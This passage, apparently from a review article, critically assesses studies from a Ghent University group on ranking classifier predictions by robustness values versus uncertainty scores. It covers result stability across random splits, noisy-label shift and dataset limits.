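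The tests also included curves for gradient boosting, random forests and XGBoost, and the odds-ratio value was a useful guide to accuracy for all three. In one example, the random forest was less accurate than the two boosting methods at first but overtook them when about 20% of predictions had been rejected. The generative forest started with the lowest accuracy in both examples shown. Someone who wants more reliable predictions may therefore gain more from a better classifier than from a better way of ranking a weak classifier's predictions.

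These experiments compare robustness values only with each other, not with uncertainty scores, and the curves use no shifted data. So they do not test whether the odds-ratio value ranks predictions better than the highest class probability on problems with three or more classes.

### How stable the results are

The papers of December 2025 and March 2026 both report areas for naive Bayes on the same 14 datasets in the standard setting, but the figures differ considerably. The area for local robustness changes by 0.019 on average, which is more than the average gap of 0.015 between local robustness and aleatoric uncertainty in the March paper. On the heart-disease data, the area for local robustness rises from 0.754 to 0.856.

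Part of this change affects all the scores together, since one random split may have a harder test set than another. A fairer check is whether the same score does better both times. The better of local robustness and aleatoric uncertainty changes on three of the 14 datasets. The results for the combined ranking are less stable. Combining these two scores beat using either alone on six datasets in December and four in March, with only lymphography in both groups. The method for choosing the weight changed between the papers, which may explain some of this.

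Random splitting is probably the main cause of the changes. On SPECT Heart, the areas for local and global robustness each match across the two papers to four decimal places, as expected if the dataset has a fixed test set. The March paper mentions no repetitions for the standard setting. Some test sets are also tiny. Lymphography has 148 items, about 59 of them in the test set, and misclassifying just the item ranked most reliable would reduce the area by 0.08, whereas the gap between local robustness and aleatoric uncertainty on this dataset is 0.01.

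The results with 50 corrupted examples are averages over seven draws, so they should be more stable. But the paper does not report how much they varied between draws, and several of the differences are very small. For example, one of local robustness's nine wins is on heart disease, where it beats total uncertainty by 0.7685 to 0.7669.

### What kind of shift the experiments contain

Both experiments with shift make the training data noisier than the test data. Suppose 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones have a fever. Flipping 20% of the values changes these shares to 74% and 26% in the training set. Fever is then 2.8 times as common in ill patients as in healthy ones, instead of nine times. This kind of corruption weakens the evidence from each feature but does not reverse it. The artificial experiment is similar, because its random distributions mostly add items whose features have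 little to do with their class.

By itself, such noise makes a classifier less confident than it should be. In the earlier example, the classifier trained at the first hospital is too confident at the second, where only 40% of the patients to whom it gives a 90% probability of illness are ill. None of these experiments shows whether robustness values would rank such overconfident predictions among the least reliable. Researchers could test this on data from different places, such as the data on heart patients from Cleveland and Hungary that Nguyen and colleagues used to test TabPFN.

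The datasets are also limited. Removing continuous features leaves out many medical measurements, such as exact blood pressure. The largest dataset in the March benchmark has only 3,000 items. All the datasets are tabular, although Detavernier and De Bock point out that distribution shift is very common in image classification.

All five papers come from one group at Ghent University, and De Bock is an author of each. The earlier studies by other groups did not compare robustness with class probabilities as a way of ranking predictions. The code for the September 2026 experiments and the odds-ratio score is public, so other researchers can run it on data with a natural shift.
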